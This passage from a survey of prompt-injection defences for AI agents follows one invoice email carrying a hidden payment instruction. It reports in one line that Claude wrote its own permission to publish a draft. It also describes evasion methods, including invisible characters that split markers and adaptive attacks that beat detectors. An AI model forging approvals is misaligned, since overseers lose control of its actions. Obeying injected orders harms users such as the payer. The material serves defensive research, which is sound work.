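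The researchers tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks with injections in the tool results. The attacker could try up to 100 versions of each injection and learn from the failures. These are the results for DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model, under attack:

| Tasks | Attack success without CoDA | Attack success with CoDA | Tasks completed without CoDA | Tasks completed with CoDA | Tasks completed with the policy applied only at the last step |
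|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.2% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Office | 28.6% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 42.9% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 54.2% | 44.4% | 0% |

The last column shows the advantage of enforcing the policy throughout. If the software replaces a forbidden value only at the end, the model can't adapt the rest of the call, and it completed no banking tasks this way. The gain on travel tasks is large mostly because the attacks badly disrupted the unprotected agent, which completed 67.9% of those tasks under AgentDojo's fixed injections.

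The zeros depend on policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds, and Cardei and colleagues treat these as an upper bound. When a language model wrote the policies from the user's request alone, attacks still failed on the chat, office and travel tasks but succeeded on 9.0% to 12.5% of the banking tasks. This may be partly because CoDA takes permitted account numbers only from the user's request or from trusted account records. If neither supplies one, CoDA doesn't restrict that field. This would happen if Maya asked an agent to pay a new supplier whose account number appears only in the invoice.

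### Origin labels

For cases like this, software can keep an origin label, a record outside the model of where each piece of data came from, and block actions that depend on untrusted sources. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the parts. If Maya asks a CaMeL agent to pay the latest invoice from Harrow Joinery, the process could run as follows:

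1. A planning model reads Maya's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values. Because of the hidden line, it returns the account ending in 7734.
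4. The interpreter stores this number in a variable with the email's label. The planning model never sees it, so the hidden line can't add a step to the program.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter passes the call, its values and their labels to a policy function. If the policy accepts account numbers only from Maya or from the firm's supplier records, the function blocks the payment.

Separating the two models protects the plan, but a false value can still enter a correct plan, and only the policy stops that value. The policy would also block the genuine account ending in 1180 if that number came from the email. The program would have to take the number from the supplier records to pay Harrow.

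*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presented FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan one step at a time. In an ordinary agent, everything the model reads goes into one context. Software has to label any combination of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted, so a single email from a stranger makes every later decision untrusted. If reading a tool result would change the context's label, FIDES therefore puts the result in a variable hidden from the planning model. When the planning model needs information from a variable, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, much as in the design by Jacob and colleagues.

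Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read the data. If a text combines two sources with permitted readers R₁ and R₂, its own permitted readers are

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

or only the people on both lists. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that allows a tool call to send data out only if every recipient may read it. Suppose Maya and her manager may read a salary list, and Maya and Harrow may read a price list. An agent that combines the two may send the result only to Maya.

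With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Attacks worked against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic agent does worse under the checks because its whole context becomes untrusted. With the checks off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced its task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

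*AutoDojo* (2026) later tested CaMeL on five models, with both fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. It reports success rates of at most 6.4% against CaMeL, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forged data may be harder to stop. Choi and colleagues got forged data past most defences against injected orders, and they argue that agents must also separate trusted from untrusted values within the data, such as an email's sender and its body. A single label for the whole email would not separate them.

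CaMeL also makes agents slower and harder to set up. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions, because the planning model has to write a program. That program must process each tool's result before the planning model has seen one, so developers must specify the format of every result in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a modest, one-time job. A harder limit is that some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's to-do list. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

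Under a cruder policy, which needs no labels on individual values, the harness withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, and never gives them back. Dongol proves that an injection then can't leak anything that the task itself wouldn't, under assumptions that include a plan fixed in advance and injections that make only one call each. The harness also has to withdraw the tools before the first untrusted text arrives, or an injection can use them first. The drawback is that an agent can't read an email and then reply to it.

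### Approvals as records

A policy can require the user's approval for a payment instead of blocking it. If the harness looks for that approval in the conversation, the model may write it itself, as Claude did when it wrote its own permission to publish Dwyer's draft. Neither a sentence in the conversation nor the model's opinion that the user wrote it is reliable evidence that the user approved.

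Instead, when Maya presses a button, the harness should create a record of her identity, the exact call and the time. Before it makes the payment, it checks for a matching record. An invented user message doesn't create one, however much it sounds like Maya. The agent must not be able to press the button itself, though, as it could if it operated the computer through its screen.

A design for tool results shows how to make such a record hard to forge. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the harness issue a signed receipt for every tool call. The signature is

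s = HMAC(k; id, tool, h(input), h(output), time)

where k is a secret key, h produces a short fingerprint of the data, and HMAC is a standard method for computing a code that nobody can produce without the key. The model receives the receipt's number but never the key. If the model then refers to a search that never happened, the harness finds no receipt for it.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial responses, two thirds of them with planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never took place and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. Looking up a receipt is exact, so the misses probably come from matching the model's prose to the receipts. That matching relies partly on the model to tag its own claims, which models did 85% to 92% of the time. The published formula for the signature doesn't include the number of results,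 so changing that number on a receipt would not invalidate the signature, although Basu states that it would.

Approvals avoid the matching problem because the harness compares one exact call with another, without interpreting any prose. Signing the approval record is useful if the record passes through files that the agent can edit, but adds little if the harness keeps the record where the agent can't write.

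The approval should cover the exact call, not just the tool. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the harness then permits the next message of any kind. An injected instruction makes the agent send her private data, and the harness blocks her real reply because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the harness refuses the injected message. A small leak remains when the private data is identical to the approved reply. The injected message then goes out slightly early, and an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns that the two match.

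Software also has to enforce the recorded decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to the software that enforces it. If a harness logs Maya's refusal but still gives the agent a working payment tool, the review is only advisory.

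### One summary through every filter

Suppose Maya's assistant summarises the Harrow email, and the summary has four faults. It contains a leaked control token and an image whose address includes the invoice amount. It also tells her to pay £4,200 to the account ending in 7734, and an invisible character splits that account number.

| Filter | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of leaked control tokens | The token disappears | The text around it |
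| Character stripping | The account number becomes one piece again | The number |
| List of permitted image servers | The image doesn't load | The rest of the summary |
| Encoding for the web page | Any stray HTML appears as text | The payment instruction |
| Origin label | The harness records that the number came from the email | The number, now with a known source |

The harness should strip invisible characters before it runs any filter that searches the text. If the invisible character had split the name of a forbidden marker, a search for that marker would have missed it, and stripping the character afterwards would have restored it.

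Restricting the summary to typed values would remove the sentence containing the payment instruction, but the account number could still get through because it is a number. Allowing only accounts that the firm has paid before would exclude 7734, but it would also exclude every new supplier.

A policy can block an agent's attempt to make the payment because of the account number's label, or require an approval record for that exact account and amount. Neither helps if Maya reads the summary and types the number into her bank's website herself. The harness could warn her that the number came from an email and isn't the one the firm paid last time, but a genuine email would produce the same warning if Harrow really had changed banks.

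## Filters that judge meaning

Most fixed rules leave a sentence in plain letters untouched, such as the instruction in Maya's summary to pay the account ending in 7734. A filter can catch that instruction only by judging what it means. Such filters miss some instructions and flag some harmless text. Most of them are also models, so the text they check can fool them.

### From phrase lists to model judges

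The simplest of these filters searches for phrases typical of injections. It takes very little compute, but most of its alarms may be false, as they were in Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, and an attacker can evade it by using other words.

A classifier is a small model trained on many examples of injections and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the share of injections the filter flags (the detection rate), but also the share of harmless texts it flags (the false-alarm rate).

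A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text along with a written question, such as whether the text tries to make an assistant do something its user didn't ask for. It needs no training for the task, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings on about 10,000 prompts. One caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false alarms. Another, which included an instruction to act as a security analyst, caught 93% with 18.9% false alarms, and it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe that reads a model's hidden states caught 68.2% of injections, compared with 46.0% for the best usable wording. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

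### Comparing an action with the request

An alternative is to check whether the user's request explains what the agent is about to do. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that is never shown the untrusted text. The judge receives the system instructions, the user's request, a short record of earlier tool calls and the proposed call. It checks whether the agent may use this tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. The researchers chose a separate judge because agents often recognise an injection when asked about it, yet still act on it during a task. An attacker's words could reach the judge only indirectly, for example in an email the agent proposes to send.

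He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, instead test what caused a tool call:

1. The agent reads the untrusted text and proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the untrusted text so that it keeps its facts but loses its force as an order. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The agent runs again from the same point, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
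4. If it proposes the same call again, the harness carries the call out. If it no longer uses that tool, the harness blocks the call. If it uses the tool with different details, a model judge decides.

The quantity behind this test is the effect of the text's orders on a call *c*,

E(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability if the text could supply facts but not give orders. A large value means that the text drove the call. Companies that host models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears.

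None of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average task took 32 seconds instead of 11, still far less than the 165 seconds for CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted data. But AttriGuard and AgentVisor check only tool calls, so Maya's summary would reach her unchecked. If the agent proposes no tool call, AttriGuard passes its answer straight to the user, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes.

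### Checks on input, output and unfinished text

An input check examines an email or web page before the model reads it. If the check works, the model never receives the injection, but the check can't catch an approval or a jailbreak script that the model invents. An output check can catch both, as well as an injected order that got past the input check. That order is harder to catch if the model has rewritten it as ordinary news, as in Maya's summary.

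An output check works best if it also receives the user's request and the source text. It could then detect that the account number comes from a line addressed to AI assistants, which can't be determined from the summary and the request alone.

Chat products often display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that needs a whole sentence to judge it will flag the sentence only after the reader has seen it. The software can remove the text from the screen, but Maya may already have copied the number. An image link is worse, because the display may request the image as soon as the address is complete. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through, which prevents further text from appearing but doesn't undo what the user has already read.

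Holding back each sentence until the filter has approved it would solve this, but would add a short delay to every answer. The filter would also have less context than if it checked the finished text, where a later sentence might explain that the assistant was quoting a fraudster. Tool calls don't involve this trade-off, because the harness has to wait for the end of a call anyway and can check the whole call before anything happens.

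### What detectors catch

Published tests mostly measure input checks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors and two model judges on the tool results an agent would receive. Two of the three test sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, came from simulated agents. τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. Liu obtained tool results that were certain to be harmless by running the benchmarks' own lists of correct tool calls without a model or an attacker.

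The detection rates below use thresholds that give a 1% false alarm rate. The second column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would have stopped at its normal threshold by flagging at least one tool result.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Detection on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
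| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best of the detectors tested on BIPIA, but it misses nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible injection score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change.

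Its training explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks Liu used for the test. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. The parts of its training data that Liu could check contained no copies of the test attacks.

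Liu set the 1% threshold on the test data, which makes every detector look better than it would in practice, where an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. False-alarm rates are a safer guide than detection rates, because detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other.

No published figure here applies directly to a summary like Maya's, but a result on BIPIA is relevant. Some BIPIA attacks change how a model answers the user's own question, instead of making it do something else. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 1% of these, though it caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions, and a question about distorted answers might have worked better.

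Detectors also do poorly on new attacks that nobody designed to evade them. *MUZZLE* (2026), a tool that searches for injections against web-browsing agents, produced 817 page views containing an injection. The detectors mostly missed these, and one from the company ProtectAI wrongly flagged over 98% of harmless pages. Some detectors caught more, up to 60%, when they received only the injected text.

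### Attackers who adapt

The tests so far used fixed attacks, but a determined attacker can change an injection that the filter stopped and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences this way, most of them in over 90% of cases, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the 12 were detectors. Attacks got past ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

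Other studies report results in the same direction. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, programming agents wrote the attacks and raised success rates against three defences by up to 50–60%.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard and three other defences against an adaptive attacker based on the one Nasr and colleagues built. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

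| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | Has a model delete injected instructions | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags calls that recur | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Runs the agent again with the text's orders weakened | 0% | 6.6% |

The 6.6% is probably too optimistic. It is based on four successes in 61 scenarios, and the people who designed the defence also ran the attack. Their attacker seems to have been weaker than Nasr and colleagues' original. It succeeded 24.6% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the original reached 96% on the same benchmark. Still, raising the limit from 200 attempts to 500 didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard, but it raised the success rate against MELON to 90.2%.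 A check on an action's cause therefore seems harder to evade than a check on a text's wording.

These studies assume an attacker who can practise. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends Maya one email doesn't get that score. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. Automated attacks with direct access to GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time. A detector can therefore stop many casual attacks, as Nasr and colleagues grant. But an attacker who can buy the same detector can practise on their own copy.

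### Why most alarms are false

Even without an adaptive attacker, a filter with good scores can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose a product generates 1,000,000 outputs, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

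In general, if a share *b* of outputs is dangerous, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless outputs. Liu's thresholds allow one in 100. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right, even with the 82.2% detection rate that Horizon-Labs achieved on AgentDojo.

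A better detector would help, but using the same filter more selectively may be easier. If the harness runs it only on payments to accounts the firm has never paid, and one in 100 of those payments is fraudulent, about two thirds of the alarms will be correct.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent reads 100 harmless tool results and the filter wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.5%, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A product that ends the task at every alarm would abandon more than a third of these harmless tasks.

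### Who pays for false alarms

An average false alarm rate also hides differences between users. False alarms are most likely for people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security writers, translators and administrators who ask for shell commands.

Shire and Kim show how hard it is to keep detectors from flagging harmless text about security. They trained three detectors and tried every threshold. None could score well on the standard test without wrongly flagging more than 10% of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources, and the best flagged about 23%. Adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar, specially written examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. One simple detector also wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal text.

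These are stress tests, so the rates in daily use should be lower. But suppose that 1% of the million outputs concern security and that the filter wrongly flags a third of them. Those outputs alone would produce about 3,300 false alarms, or two thirds of the total. Most users would never see a false alarm, but someone who writes about security would see several a day and would probably switch the filter off or change products. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work and lost trust in the safeguard among the harms of false alarms.

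A filter can raise an alarm over formatting rather than an instruction. Liu found that PIGuard wrongly flagged 24.6% of the introductory pages of software projects, mostly because of tables, badges and links. Removing this markup before the check reduced the rate to 5.6%. Operators can do this without retraining, but in Liu's tests on agents, such changes did little to improve detection at a low false-alarm rate.

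### What to do after an alarm

Because a filter is often wrong, what the software does after an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a filter flags the sentence about the new account in Maya's summary:

| Response | If Harrow's account hasn't changed | If Harrow really has changed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Block the summary | Maya doesn't see the false number, but has no summary | She has to read the email herself |
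| Delete the sentence | She doesn't see the false number and may never learn of the attempt | She pays the old account |
| Quote the sentence and name its source | She learns that the email contains the claim and can check it | She learns the same and can check it |
| Add a general warning | She may check the number, or overlook the warning | She may ignore the next warning |
| Ask her before continuing | She can phone Harrow | She spends a few minutes on a call |

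Blocking is the safest response when the filter is right, but false alarms can stop a lot of legitimate work. When Ying and colleagues ended a task at every alarm from a ProtectAI detector, the agent completed 40% of its tasks with no attack present, compared with 85% when unprotected. In the example with a million outputs, there are about 53 false alarms for every true one, so blocking is worthwhile on average only if a dangerous output does at least 53 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. A fraudulent payment of £4,200 easily does that much harm, but an unwanted recommendation in a restaurant guide may not.

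A filter can delete the passage it flags and keep the rest of the output. PromptArmor does this to incoming text with little effect on ordinary tasks. But deletion hides the attempt, and it ruins work that depends on exact wording, such as translation.

When a person will read the output, the best default is to quote the flagged passage with its source, because this keeps all the content and does little harm if the filter was wrong. An origin label lets the harness name the source reliably. If the next reader is an agent that can pay invoices, the harness should withhold the passage or remove the agent's payment tool before passing it on.

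A warning works only if somebody notices it, and most participants in the study by Li and colleagues noticed nothing wrong even after an alert. Asking users about something they know is more reliable, but 5,000 unnecessary questions would soon cause approval fatigue.

AgentVisor also lets an agent revise a call that raised an alarm. It returns the reason for the alarm and what the agent may still do, and the agent proposes a new call. This helps it finish the user's task after a false alarm or an attack. Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65% and a loss of 1.45% in completed tasks, though only against hand-written attacks. The harness carries out the revised call without checking it again, which an adaptive attacker might exploit.

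### What developers ask of the model

The model can also make this judgement itself as it reads. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to instructions in tool results, attached files or quoted text. The model should treat them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to help.

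A model that treats a hidden instruction as information can quote it to Maya or leave it out without obeying it in either case. Wanjura and colleagues found that models seldom mention such text. In a summary of an invoice, a short note that the email contains an instruction for AI assistants would be more useful than leaving it out.

### Training a model to resist

Training a model to resist injections can also stop it from following legitimate instructions, as in the unfinished password change that Dhouib and colleagues described. They count that as a failure too. Their method, RAISED, starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen and invents tasks with working tools, including many that an agent can complete only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It solves them, then writes injections for the same tool results. The other copy learns to continue as the frozen copy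 did without the injection. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for token i after the clean text, pᵢ is the trained copy's set after either the clean or the injected text, and KL measures how far the two differ. The legitimate guidance is present in both versions, so ignoring it would increase the loss.

The researchers tested the method on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose outside material contains both injections and instructions the agent has to follow. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model from Google:

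| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 61.7% | 55.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.9% | 60.0% | 34.1% |
| SecAlign++, an earlier training method | 1.0% | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| RAISED | 1.6% | 60.0% | 55.5% |

SecAlign++ is about as secure as RAISED, but the agent completes far fewer tasks with it. Prompt Guard 2 hardly affects harmless tasks, but under attack the agent completes fewer tasks with it than with no defence, because the filter also removes material the task needs. RAISED also helped Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted attacks well, reducing the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%.

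All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the figures for RAISED don't measure how well it would withstand an attacker who adapts. MetaSecAlign had also looked secure on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time, before Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

Training a model to continue as if the injection were absent doesn't teach it to report the injection. The model would probably give Maya a summary with the correct account number and no sign that anyone had tried to change it, though the researchers didn't test this.
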